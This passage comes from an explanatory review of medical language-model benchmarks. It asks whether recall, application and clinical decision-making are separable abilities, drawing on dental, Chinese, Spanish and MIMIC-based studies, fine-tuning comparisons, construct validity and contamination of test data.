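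Qiu and colleagues trained a model that, like the gatekeeper in SDBench, generates plausible results for tests that nobody performed. They used it as a simulated hospital to train a second model, DiagAgent, to diagnose patients. On MIMIC-IV cases, the largest version of DiagAgent reached an examination recall of 52.1%, more than four times that of the strongest competitors, and an accuracy of 62.6%, over ten points higher than the next best. This fits the idea that ordering more of the right tests improves diagnosis. However, the training rewarded accurate diagnoses as well as relevant tests, so the higher recall may not explain the higher accuracy.

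End-point accuracy remains modest on some newer tests. *CDPR* (2026) reports accuracy, the number of examinations and their cost separately, and GPT-5.4's accuracy averaged 45.3% across MIMIC-IV and two other sets of cases. MAI-DxO reached 80% on the separate set of emergency cases that Microsoft added to its study in October 2026. Results at the decision level therefore depend heavily on the patients, the rules and the system.

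### Three levels of dentistry

Most of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested are now obsolete. For newer ones, the largest comparison across three levels comes from dentistry. Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GlobalDentBench*, tested 12 models on 8,978 questions from 88 countries and regions. Their levels resemble the recall, application and decision levels but differ at the top:

- Knowledge recall covers established dental facts, with no real reasoning about a patient.
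- Routine reasoning asks for a diagnosis or treatment that follows from the main features of a typical case.
- Individualised reasoning requires the model to take account of something particular to the patient, such as a badly designed denture that affects the treatment plan.

At the third level, the model reads the whole question and answers once instead of making a series of choices, so we can't tell from a low score whether it would order the right X-ray.

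The average score was 74.0% on recall, 55.6% on routine reasoning and 35.7% on individualised reasoning. All 12 models scored lower at each level than at the one before, and none reached 50% at the third. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance, but the questions at the three levels differ in more than the reasoning they require.

A language model assigned the levels by labelling each question twice. If the two labels differed, it labelled the question a third time and the majority decided. This makes the labels more stable, although a model can repeat the same mistake. Six senior dentists helped check the benchmark. They accepted 99.98% of the multiple-choice and short-answer questions and 96.8% of a sample of the case-based ones, but these figures measure the quality of the questions, not agreement about the levels.

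Each question format also comes from a different source. All 3,679 multiple-choice questions come from licensing exams, all 3,709 short-answer questions from textbooks, and all 1,590 case-based questions from published case reports. The models averaged 81.3% on multiple-choice questions, 64.5% on short-answer questions and 22.3% on case-based questions. A level with many case-based questions will therefore have a low score, whatever kind of thinking it requires.

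Zhao, Liang and colleagues try to prevent this by giving each format equal weight within a level. That works only if all three formats appear at every level. The recall level probably has hardly any case-based questions, because its definition excludes real case reasoning and the researchers accepted a case-based question only if it required clinical reasoning.

The overall averages fit this suspicion. Exam and textbook questions together average 72.9%, close to the 74.0% for recall, and all three formats together average 56.1%, close to the 55.6% for routine reasoning. The drop between the first two levels could therefore come entirely from adding case-based questions. Format is less likely to explain all of the next drop, because textbook and case-based questions alone average 43.4%, well above the 35.7% for individualised reasoning. Scores for each format at each level would show how much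 of each drop is due to format.

The three formats also have different scoring rules. A multiple-choice answer must match the key, and a judge model marks each short answer right or wrong. For a case-based question, the judge looks for five key points worth 20% each. In one example, a 66-year-old man has had recurrent abscesses around a tooth for three years. Gemini 3 Flash proposed a root canal treatment, a waiting period and then surgery, during which the dentist would check for a fractured root. It lost 20% because the real dentists had ruled out a fracture when the tooth responded to the root canal treatment, a result the question didn't mention.

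An answer can miss key points without being dangerous. The average answer to a case-based question covered little more than one of the five key points, yet the judge classed 69.0% of the answers as safe or low-risk. It classed 26.5% as likely to cause reversible harm, such as treatment in the wrong order, and 4.5% as a risk of irreversible or life-threatening harm. These safety ratings are probably more useful to a dental clinic than the 22.3% score.

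Gemini 3 Flash marked all the answers, including its own, as it was also one of the 12 models tested. It came second overall with 61.6%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (63.3%) and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (59.7%). Two dentists reviewed a sample of its judgements and accepted 98.2%, so large errors are unlikely. A slight preference for its own answers could still have put it in second place, since it was only 1.9 points ahead of third. But that preference couldn't explain the drop across levels, which also appears in the other 11 models.

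### A near-perfect score on recall

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper drop with models from late 2026. Its benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, has 1,536 items in Chinese. The first level has multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. The second asks an explicit question about a patient and supplies the information needed to answer it. The third presents a real laboratory report, including irrelevant results, and the model must work out what the problem is.

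All ten models scored between 97.5% and 99.7% on the guideline questions, which tested recall. Their scores were lower and varied much more at the other two levels, ranging from 29.2% to 65.8% at the second and from 18.2% to 44.7% at the third.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The first level is multiple choice, while the other two require written answers, which a grading program marks against physicians' criteria. Answers scored about 5.8 points higher for every extra 1,000 characters. The levels also cover different medical content, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues say the drop cannot be attributed to task difficulty alone. Two of the ten models did not clearly drop between the second and third levels. One scored about the same on both, and the other, a medical system called OpenEvidence, rose from 36.3% to 44.7%.

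With the laboratory reports, the models earned 77.0% of the points for spotting the relevant findings but only 16.5% of those for matching the findings to published evidence. To earn the evidence points, an answer had to state the rule that applied and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline. As in Zhou and colleagues' case task, the prompt did not request everything that was scored, since it asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion about a patient and still lose these points.

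The models also earned only 16.0% of the points for recommending what to do next, which is closer to what a patient would care about. No physicians took the test, so it is unclear how many of those points a doctor would have earned.

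## Are recall, application and decision-making separate abilities?

Recall and application are hard to tell apart, because models that do well on exam questions also do well on rewritten versions of them. The abilities needed for hospital tasks are more clearly distinct from those needed for exams. One training experiment improved exam scores much more than decisions about patients. However, hospital tasks also tend to require longer answers and closer attention to instructions, so part of the difference may have little to do with clinical judgement.

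### When do two levels need two tests?

A drop in scores from one level to the next shows only that the next level is harder. In this invented example, the levels differ greatly in difficulty, but separate tests would still waste money.

| Model | Recall (%) | Application (%) | Decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 10 |

Every model scores 50 points lower on decision-making than on recall, but the models rank in the same order on all three tests. Subtracting 20 and 50 points from a fifth model's recall score would probably give roughly its application and decision-making scores.

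Testing each level separately is worthwhile if models rank differently at different levels, or if a change to a model, such as extra training, raises its score at one level without changing its score at another.

Correlational and experimental evidence can disagree. In a primary school, taller pupils tend to know more words because they are older, but vocabulary lessons don't make them taller. Similarly, large recent models may lead at every level because their developers improved many abilities at once. A correlation is enough for a hospital that only wants to pick the best model, but changing one thing and seeing which scores move is a better way to find out whether the abilities are separate.

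### Size, fine-tuning and reasoning

Zhou and colleagues published scores at all three levels for 28 general-purpose models. A rank correlation measures how similar the order of the models is on two tests. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these scores, the rank correlation is 0.99 between recall and application and 0.89 between recall and hospital cases. Application scores predict the order on the hospital cases no better than recall scores do, with a correlation of 0.88.

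Recall and application scores match almost perfectly partly because the application tasks are rewrites of the recall questions. The 28 models also range from very weak to strong, which makes high correlations more likely. Among the ten models with the best recall scores, the correlation between recall and case scores is 0.77. Even so, the results look much more like the invented table than like what three separate abilities would produce.

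Zhou and colleagues also looked for changes that affect the levels differently, and found that model size matters most at the application level. This finding depends on measuring gains as ratios. Llama 3 comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The larger version scored 1.6 times as high on recall, 3.4 times as high on application and 1.7 times as high on cases. In percentage points, the gains were 24, 28 and 7. The ratio for application is large partly because the small model scored very low on correcting a proposed answer. For Qwen2.5, the gains on recall and application were about equal in percentage points. Larger models did better at every level, as we would expect if all three levels depended on a single general ability.

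Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen kind of data such as medical text, gives a sharper contrast. The table compares eight medical models with the general models they were built from.

| Medical model | Built from | Recall (points) | Application (points) | Cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalCamel-70B | Llama2-70B | +2.9 | +3.6 | −3.0 |
| Med42-70B | Llama2-70B | +11.9 | +6.8 | −0.9 |
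| Meditron-70B | Llama2-70B | +2.6 | +3.0 | −4.8 |
| Med42-v2-8B | Llama3-8B | +8.6 | +14.7 | +0.7 |
| Med42-v2-70B | Llama3-70B | +2.1 | +4.0 | −5.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | Llama3-8B | +4.8 | +6.9 | −2.9 |
| Meditron3-70B | Llama3-70B | +3.4 | −0.9 | −7.5 |
| MMed-Llama3-8B | Llama3-8B | +0.4 | +4.0 | −10.2 |

After fine-tuning, all eight models improved on recall and seven improved on application, but seven did worse on the cases. This result would justify a separate test of decision-making, but fine-tuning may have damaged something other than clinical judgement. Meditron-70B and MMed-Llama3-8B scored close to zero on the cases because they repeated the instructions or wrote irrelevant text. Five of the other six models also did worse on the cases.

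Those five may have had a milder form of the same problem. They had sample answers to copy on the exam questions and rewrites but not on the cases, where they had to follow a protocol over several turns. The researchers also compared the medical models' case scores with those of general models trained to follow instructions. The drop therefore shows that medical fine-tuning can leave a model worse at running a case, but not that the model reasons worse about patients.

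Results for reasoning models are mixed. OpenAI's o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini, which Zhou and colleagues treat as its non-reasoning counterpart, by 22 points on recall and 27 on application, but by only about one point on the cases. Of the 28 models, o3-mini ranked second on recall but seventh on the cases, where Llama3-70B beat it despite scoring 19 points lower on recall. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, clearly beat DeepSeek-V3 at all three levels.

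The full-path formula may explain o3-mini's poor result. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the model's diagnosis was right, so it may have diagnosed many more patients correctly than GPT-4o-mini but lost credit by ordering fewer tests.

### Training on textbooks or on patients

Comparing finished models leaves much uncontrolled, because their developers used different data and methods. In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training five copies of each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five copies of each model received the same amount of text on the same schedule, so differences between them should come from the kind of text.

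The researchers trained one copy only on textbook-style material: textbook passages, answers to general questions about diseases and drugs, and MedMCQA questions that mention no patient. They trained another only on patient-based material: MedMCQA questions about a patient, and hospital records from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. They hid the later parts of each record, so the model had to predict a diagnosis, treatment or destination from what the doctors knew at that stage. They trained the other three copies on mixtures of the two.

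The tests included exam questions and five tasks built from MIMIC-III records. The table gives results for the two unmixed copies and the original models. MedQA's Step 1 questions come from the part of the US licensing exam that focuses on basic science, while Steps 2 and 3 focus on patient care.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, textbook | Qwen, patient | Llama, original | Llama, textbook | Llama, patient |
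|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, no patient (%) | 55.8 | 68.6 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| MedMCQA, with a patient (%) | 59.6 | 67.2 | 71.6 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| MedQA, Step 1 (%) | 50.2 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| MedQA, Steps 2 and 3 (%) | 50.7 | 57.1 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| Hospital service that should treat the patient (%) | 34 | 59 | 73 | 68 | 77 | 81 |
| Main diagnosis (%) | 72 | 76 | 83 | 56 | 55 | 72 |
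| Drugs at discharge (F1) | 19.4 | 16.2 | 30.2 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Destination after discharge (%) | 15 | 26 | 52 | 16 | 31 | 57 |

F1 combines what fraction of the correct drugs the model listed with what fraction of the drugs it listed were correct. The patient-trained copies also did better on the fifth hospital task, writing instructions for the patient.

Patient-based data helped on both exams and hospital tasks. It was almost as good as textbook material on questions that mention no patient, and much better on the hospital tasks. Textbook material mainly helped on exams. It raised Qwen's accuracy on the main diagnosis by four points and lowered Llama's by one, while patient-based data raised Qwen's by 11 and Llama's by 16. A mixture containing one-quarter patient-based data gave Qwen most of the benefit on the hospital tasks, but only about half of it on discharge drugs.

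Results differ more between exams and hospital tasks than between recall and application. Textbook material raised Qwen's score on Steps 2 and 3 by 6.4 points, slightly more than it raised the Step 1 score. On most of the exam tests, the textbook and patient copies differ by a point or less, which could easily be chance.

A further experiment with Qwen comes closer to separating recall from application. It covered only diseases that appeared in both kinds of training material. The textbook copy was better at listing a disease's symptoms from its name, scoring 64.7 against the patient copy's 57.7. The patient copy was better at naming a disease from its typical symptoms, scoring 35.1 against 30.2. Each copy was therefore better at the task its training data exercised, although both improved on the original model at both tasks.

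Fan and colleagues call the failure of textbook knowledge to carry over to clinical reasoning a "knowing-doing gap", but their count of Qwen's errors makes knowledge and reasoning look less clearly separate. They classed 229 of the original model's errors as gaps in knowledge, compared with 195 after textbook training and 182 after patient-based training. The model apparently learned facts at least as well from patient cases as from textbooks.

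The main weakness is that the patient-trained copies were trained on the same database used in the test, and on similar tasks. Some of their advantage may come from knowing how this hospital writes its records. General practice in following instructions also helps. Qwen's official instruction-trained version, which received none of this study's training, predicted the patient's destination correctly 43% of the time, compared with 26% for the textbook copy. It still scored below the patient-trained copy on all five tasks, so that copy probably learned something more from patient data. It is unknown whether the result holds for models many times larger.

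### How well do exam scores predict clinical performance?

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies of medical tasks. They checked whether models with higher benchmark scores also did better in those studies. MedQA was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Medical benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.79 on average.

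Many of the studies' tasks resembled exams, although the studies were supposed to represent real clinical settings. Vignettes made up 39% of the results, quizzes 23% and specialist board examinations 16%. Two-thirds of the results came from multiple-choice questions, and experts rated the answers for the rest. The figure of 0.59 therefore comes largely from comparing one exam with another, and the link with work on a ward could be weaker.

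The breakdown by task supports that worry. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.80 with performance on choosing treatments (based on only five tasks) and 0.70 with both diagnosis and clinical knowledge. The correlation was 0.52 for answering patients' questions, 0.48 for overall management and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text. Pulling a drug dose out of a long note is simpler than diagnosis in Bloom's terms, so the lowest correlation is with a fairly low-level skill that exams rarely test.

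However, noise lowers all these correlations. The typical task compared only three or four models. With three, swapping two adjacent ranks cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were also missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the models' other scores. The true relationship may therefore be stronger than the correlation of 0.59 suggests.

A more controlled comparison gives a similar figure. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 small open models on eight exam-style benchmarks and on its own MR-Bench, which uses 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV. In one MR-Bench task, the model is given a patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and existing drugs, and picks the drugs missing from a partly hidden prescription list. In the other, it picks the procedures the patient needs. Each question has eight options,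 and more than one can be right. The model receives all its information at once, so MR-Bench tests hospital decisions but not a series of them.

The rank correlation between MedQA and MR-Bench is 0.53, so a model's rank on MedQA only roughly predicts its rank on MR-Bench, and many models are misplaced. Med42-v2-8B, for example, ranked fifteenth of 19 on MedQA but fourth on MR-Bench. Averaging all eight exam-style benchmarks raises the correlation to 0.66, so part of the mismatch comes from relying on a single exam. Qwen3-8B ranked first on both the exam average and MR-Bench.

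Ten of the 13 medical models improved on both MedQA and MR-Bench after medical fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues point out that fine-tuning sometimes raised exam scores and lowered MR-Bench scores, which happened with two models. MedGemma-4B gained 13.5 points on MedQA over the model it was built from and lost 10.2 on MR-Bench, while m1-7B gained 13.7 and lost 1.3. The remaining model, ClinicalGPT-R1, did worse on both tests, but its files appear to have been faulty.

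The HuatuoGPT-o1 training method improved Llama's MR-Bench score by 31% but Qwen's by only 1.5%, probably because the Qwen base model was much stronger to begin with. Zhou and colleagues' finding that medical fine-tuning lowers scores on cases therefore doesn't extend to every kind of hospital decision. It may be limited to tests in which a model has to manage a conversation and order its own examinations.

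### Checking a benchmark against hospital records

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that developers should have to demonstrate it with hospital data. Examiners have spent decades checking that licensing exams measure something useful about human doctors, but nobody has a comparable reason to think the exams do so for language models.

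Psychologists face this problem whenever they test something they cannot observe directly. They can check a depression questionnaire by comparing its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses (criterion validity). They can also check that the scores agree with other measures of depression (convergent validity) and do not simply track something unrelated (discriminant validity).

If Bloom's levels are separate abilities, two different tests of decision-making should agree more closely with each other than either does with a test of recall. The two decision-making tests also have to use different formats. Otherwise, two simulations might agree only because both require the model to order medical tests in the right form.

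Alaa and colleagues applied the criterion check to MedQA. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten notes from a large academic hospital, each with a doctor's plan that involved the same drug or diagnosis. They then tested seven models on the questions and the matching cases. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the hospital cases, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%. The models' rankings on the two tests were essentially unrelated.

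GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which is weak evidence about its medical knowledge. But the rankings hardly agree even without GPT-4. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, and the exam vignettes and hospital notes differed even when they shared a diagnosis. The notes contained many more medical details, most of them probably irrelevant to the decision.

The researchers also asked whether a model that answers a question correctly can handle the matching hospital cases. They report that a correct answer makes little difference, because accuracy on those cases was only slightly higher than on the hospital cases overall. That comparison understates the link, since the overall figure includes the cases that match correct answers. A better comparison is with the cases that match wrong answers. Orpomed, a medical model, had 38% accuracy on cases matching questions it had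 answered correctly and, working back from the published figures, about 11% on cases matching questions it had answered wrongly. For GPT-4, the figures were 29% and about 26%. Exam answers therefore helped predict how well some models handled hospital cases, but were almost no help in predicting this for GPT-4.

Alaa and colleagues argue that exams still need validating because privacy rules make hospitals reluctant to share the records needed to test models directly. They suggest that each hospital test models on both public benchmarks and its own cases, then publish only how well the benchmarks predicted the results on its cases. Developers could then choose benchmarks that had predicted results well at hospitals like their customers'. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, includes a similar requirement but gives full marks on it for even preliminary evidence,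 such as a small clinical validation.

### Could one general ability explain the scores?

A simpler alternative to separate abilities is that some models are better than others at most things. On this view, a correlation of 0.59 is substantial. Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement based on how many pairs of models two tests rank in the same order. Its value of 0.52 for MedQA means that, ignoring ties, the model with the higher exam score also did better on the clinical task in about three out of four pairs, which is useful information for a hospital with a small testing budget.

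Other benchmarks predicted clinical performance almost as well despite having no medical content. Their rank correlations with it were 0.54 for a set of school mathematics problems and 0.52 for a set of short programming tasks. Since neither set tests medical knowledge, something else must explain the correlations, such as general ability or careful instruction-following.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, found comparable agreement with tests that look quite different from exams. They ranked 71 models on 1,100 multiple-choice medical questions. Of these models, 36 also appeared in a public ranking based on which of two medical answers people preferred, and the two rankings agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs of models. The multiple-choice results also clearly agreed with results on safety judgements and open-ended clinical questions, but not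 with results on summarising notes. There the correlation was slightly negative, although only 14 models had scores on both tests.

Outside medicine, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. If the same is true of medical tests, most of the difference between two models in decision-making would already show up in their recall scores.

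But a shared factor doesn't rule out separate abilities, since developers may have improved many of them at once. The factor also helps least with a hospital's hardest choice, between a few leading models with nearly equal exam scores. That choice depends on the variation the factor doesn't explain, which can be large, as the results for fine-tuned models show.

A good test of that variation would compare current models across levels while keeping the format the same. Zhao and colleagues come close with the two upper levels of Med Evidence Bench, where some models ranked very differently. OpenEvidence came seventh on the explicit questions and first on the laboratory reports, while Qwen3.8-Max fell from third to ninth. The rank correlation between the two levels was only 0.19, but with ten models its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, which is compatible with both a strong link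 and no link.

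## Does an order drawn from human learning hold for machines?

Separate scores for recall, application and decision-making are useful only if these levels apply to machines. Testers who use them assume that the higher levels build on the lower ones, that people can tell which level a question belongs to, and that a question requires the same kind of thinking from a model as from a student. Research on students loosely supports the order, and raters who share a set of rules usually agree on a question's level. There is much less reason to think a model answers an "application" question by applying knowledge. The question may have been in its training data, or the model may have found the answer without using the evidence the examiner intended.

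### Do the higher levels build on the lower ones?

If each level builds on the one before, as Bloom's group assumed, higher-level questions should usually be harder, because they require everything a lower-level question does and more. Seddon reviewed the research on students in 1978 and concluded that nobody had shown whether the hierarchy existed. The evidence supporting it is mostly about the order of the lower levels. Three-level medical tests merge the top levels into one, so the weaker evidence for those levels hardly affects these tests.

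Medical exams give the order only weak support. Hamamoto, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, analysed 771 final-year students' answers to a test that ten Brazilian medical schools gave in 2018. Two experts sorted its 119 questions into low, intermediate and high levels. On average, 29% of students answered a low-level question incorrectly, compared with 34% for an intermediate question and 36% for a high-level one. These differences are in the expected direction but are small enough to be due to chance.

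A panel's guesses predicted each question's difficulty better than its Bloom level did. Students' error rates averaged 28% on questions the panel expected to be easy, 37% on medium ones and 49% on difficult ones. An examiner who wants to know how hard a question is should therefore ask colleagues to estimate it rather than rely on its Bloom level.

High-level questions separated strong students from weak ones slightly better than low-level questions did, with an average discrimination index of 0.35 against 0.28. But Kibble and Johnson, whose earlier study Hamamoto and colleagues cite, found no link between a question's Bloom level and either its difficulty or its discrimination.

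A much larger set of questions shows a steeper drop at the top. *Development and Test-Item Analysis of a Freely Available 1900-Item Question Bank*, which covers rheumatology, reports an average difficulty index of 0.677 for knowledge questions and 0.405 for evaluation questions. A lower index means a harder question. Comprehension questions, at 0.715, were slightly easier than knowledge questions, which reverses the expected order of the bottom two levels. Difficulty also varied widely within each level.

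The best defence of the order is that knowledge is cumulative, so people need the basic facts before they can work with them. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for teachers, makes this argument while accepting that the cognitive science behind many such taxonomies has flaws. The argument is convincing for students, and it is compatible with the exam results because it doesn't depend on which questions are harder. A doctor who has never heard of alkaptonuria cannot suspect it in a man with a painful shoulder.

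Models also need facts, as GPT-4's misdiagnosis of somatisation disorder showed. But the steps of a doctor's work aren't always hard for them in the order we would expect. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* reports that models did badly at listing the possible diagnoses, yet every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. A teacher would be surprised to see this in a student. The final question came with more information, so the models may not have needed a good list to answer it. Even so, success at a late step is poor evidence that a model can do the earlier ones.

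Some researchers think models are weakest in the middle of the hierarchy. *TCMI-F-6D benchmark construction and quantitative assessment of interdisciplinary foundational competencies*, a study of traditional Chinese medicine informatics, cites evidence of a pronounced weakness at "application". This is hard to reconcile with the neurology exam results, where the strongest recent models scored no lower on questions that required more than recall. The two claims may concern different tasks, since researchers use "application" for tasks as different as using a dosing formula and answering a rewritten exam question.

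### Can people agree on a question's level?

Agreement between raters depends heavily on what they judge. Models asked to label neurology questions matched one team's labels well but barely matched another's. Human raters have done better, at least when they used the same rules.

A study of questions written by AI reports some of the highest agreement between raters. In *Evaluating cognitive depth of AI-generated multiple-choice questions with Bloom's Taxonomy*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) uploaded chapters of a head and neck anatomy textbook to five models and asked each for 60 questions, with a set number at each level. Two dentists who teach the subject rated every question from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its intended level. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.74 for remembering to 0.86 for applying.

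Nearly all of the remembering questions received the top rating, and kappa tends to fall when ratings hardly vary, so the low figure for that level doesn't mean that recall is the hardest to judge. The models had most trouble writing questions that required analysis. For ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, the median rating at that level was 3.5, while no model's median fell below 4 at any other level. The raters agreed well about the analysis questions too (0.81), so the problem seems to lie in the questions. There were only 30 questions at that level, six from each model.

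One of ChatGPT-4o's questions shows how a label can overstate the level of thinking a question requires. It asks which structure a surgeon should prioritise when repairing a displaced cheekbone, and offers four options. ChatGPT-4o wrote it for the combined level of evaluating and creating, and the dentists gave it a 3. The wording suggests that the student must design an operation, but knowing which joint between the bones restores the shape of the cheek is enough to answer it.

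Nguyen and colleagues told the raters the intended level of each question. Sorting unlabelled questions is harder, because the raters have to choose the level themselves. In *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions*, the director of a pharmacy course put every question in the study at the bottom level, knowledge and comprehension. A commercial labelling tool gave the same label to at least 96% of ChatGPT's questions, but it classed 14% of the instructor's questions in the 2024 course as analysis, a label the director rejected.

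Raters in one study can also agree almost perfectly with each other but disagree with raters in another study, because the two studies define the levels differently. The Brazilian experts placed 52 of their 119 multiple-choice questions at the highest level, which they reserved for synthesis and evaluation. A stricter rule would probably have moved many of these to lower levels. *Standardised LLM Classification Prompt*, a set of instructions for labelling 200 Turkish dental questions, allows "evaluate" only when a question requires the test-taker to judge competing alternatives by explicit criteria.

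The right label for a question may depend on who is answering it. *Examining Bloom's Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions* describes an experiment in which teachers wrote lower-order and higher-order questions and students judged which were which. Students who answered wrongly or lacked confidence were more likely to call a question higher-order, while stronger students tended to see the questions as lower-order.

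Both groups may have been right about their own thinking. A student who has seen several patients with gout recognises the swollen big toe at once, while a beginner has to reason from the symptoms to the disease. The teacher's label fits an imagined student somewhere between the two. A leading model was trained on far more medical text than any student has read, so a label that suits a second-year class may well be wrong for the model.

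### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

If questions demanded the same thinking from people and models, we would expect both to find roughly the same ones hard. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, checked this with 839 multiple-choice questions from the January 2026 exams that Spain uses to award specialist training places in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three of Anthropic's Claude models, each with two prompts, for a total of 12 set-ups.

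The best set-up answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. In medicine it missed one of 203 questions, while the average candidate got about 65% right. But the order of difficulty was different for the models and the candidates. On the 828 questions with complete data, the rank correlation between the share of candidates and the share of set-ups that answered correctly was only 0.40.

A correlation that low could reflect how few mistakes the models made. All 12 set-ups answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so the results cannot show which of those are harder for a model. The researchers therefore simulated results in which each question had a single difficulty for everyone and the models were better than people by the same amount on every question. The simulation also included the crowding of scores near full marks.

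| Measure | Observed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between difficulty for candidates and for models | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Questions that fewer than half of candidates but all 12 set-ups got right | 147 | 51 |
| Questions that at least 80% of candidates but fewer than half of the set-ups got right | 0 | About 0 |

Crowding near full marks lowers the correlation, but not as far as 0.40. Of the questions candidates found hard, nearly three times as many were easy for the models as the simulation predicted. This counts against the idea that a model is just an unusually good candidate, but doesn't rule out every version of it, since the models' advantage could vary between questions in ways the simulation left out. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also ran each set-up only once.

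A different order of difficulty is weak evidence of a different kind of thinking. A person with an ordinary mind who had memorised every textbook would find obscure facts easy and produce a similar pattern. The researchers also did not sort the questions by Bloom level, so we can't tell whether the mismatch comes from recall or application.

The models' mistakes looked quite similar to the candidates'. Of the models' 672 wrong answers, 63.7% were the wrong option that candidates chose most often. If the models had chosen wrong options in the same proportions as the candidates, the figure would have been 64.9%. The models also stated less confidence on questions that divided the candidates, averaging about 87 out of 100, compared with 94 where most candidates chose the same answer.

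The researchers also tried to find out how GPT-5.2 had reached its correct answers by having Claude Opus classify 238 of its explanations. Claude labelled 59% as factual recall and 35% as clinical reasoning. In medicine, it labelled 37% as recall and 62% as clinical reasoning. No clinician checked these labels, and a model's explanation can have little to do with how it found the answer, so the figures are only indirect evidence of the level at which GPT-5.2 worked.

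### How application turns into recall

A question tests application only if the problem is new to the person or model answering it. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, which sorts the questions in a medical school exam, defines "apply" questions as those that require students to use their knowledge on new problems or in new contexts. Examiners can usually judge what is new to their students because they know the course, but they rarely know what a model was trained on.

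A student who has never seen the MedQA question about the 25-year-old with shoulder pain has to work out the disease before naming the enzyme. A model trained on the question and its answer can connect the wording directly with "homogentisic acid oxidase" and get the same mark without identifying the disease. A reader can't tell from the question's wording whether a model has done this.

Exact copies are the clearest case, but many practice questions also describe the same disease with the same few clues, so a model may learn that dark urine and painful joints lead to this enzyme without having seen this patient. Students learn the same way from question banks, and doctors use such patterns to recognise familiar illnesses. This works well for a typical patient but is riskier when one detail makes the usual answer wrong. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite research in which physicians solved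 vignettes designed to trigger a habitual answer, but models failed on them.

They also cite estimates that as much as 91.8% of some test material had leaked into training data, and studies in which scores fell after researchers rewrote the questions. How much leakage varies between models and benchmarks is disputed. In 2026, a paper in *Nature Medicine* reported that general models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence, which makes one of those tools, replied that the general models had already been exposed to common benchmark questions. OpenEvidence had an interest in that conclusion, but it could still be right.

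The Spanish exams suggest that memorised questions are not the main reason for the general models' high scores. OpenAI and Anthropic had released the tested models before candidates sat the exams, so the exact questions were probably absent from their training data. GPT-5.2 still scored between 96.6% and 99.5% in medicine. OpenEvidence scored 82.6% on the 172 medical questions for which the researchers had its answers, and full marks on the other 31 would have raised its score to only about 85%.

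New questions can still resemble old ones. Spanish examiners ask about the same diseases every year, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not test whether the models had seen similar material. Their results make it unlikely that the models were reciting stored answers to these questions, but do not show how many the models solved by matching a familiar pattern.

Changing the form of a question can help to separate the two. A model that knows the medicine should give the same answer when the options are reordered or the patient's story is reworded. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReMedQA* that a single accuracy score is a poor measure of competence because models change their answers after such small alterations. A changed answer is good evidence that the model's knowledge is unreliable, but a stable answer is weaker evidence of competence, because a model that has memorised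 a fixed link between a disease and an enzyme will also give the same reply every time.

### Right answers without the evidence

A model can also answer a question it has never seen without doing what the examiner intended. In the Spanish exams, always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, evidently because examiners tend to write the right answer more fully than the wrong ones. The models could hardly have scored over 90% this way, and after allowing for difficulty, they did no better on questions where such clues pointed to the right answer.

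Some of the nursing and pharmacy questions came with an image, which the researchers did not give to the models. On the 24 of these questions that the researchers could compare with candidates' results, the models still answered 71.2% correctly. They scored much higher, 95.1%, on the other questions in those exams, so the images did matter. But because the models saw no images, a hospital can't use the 71.2% to judge how well they read scans.

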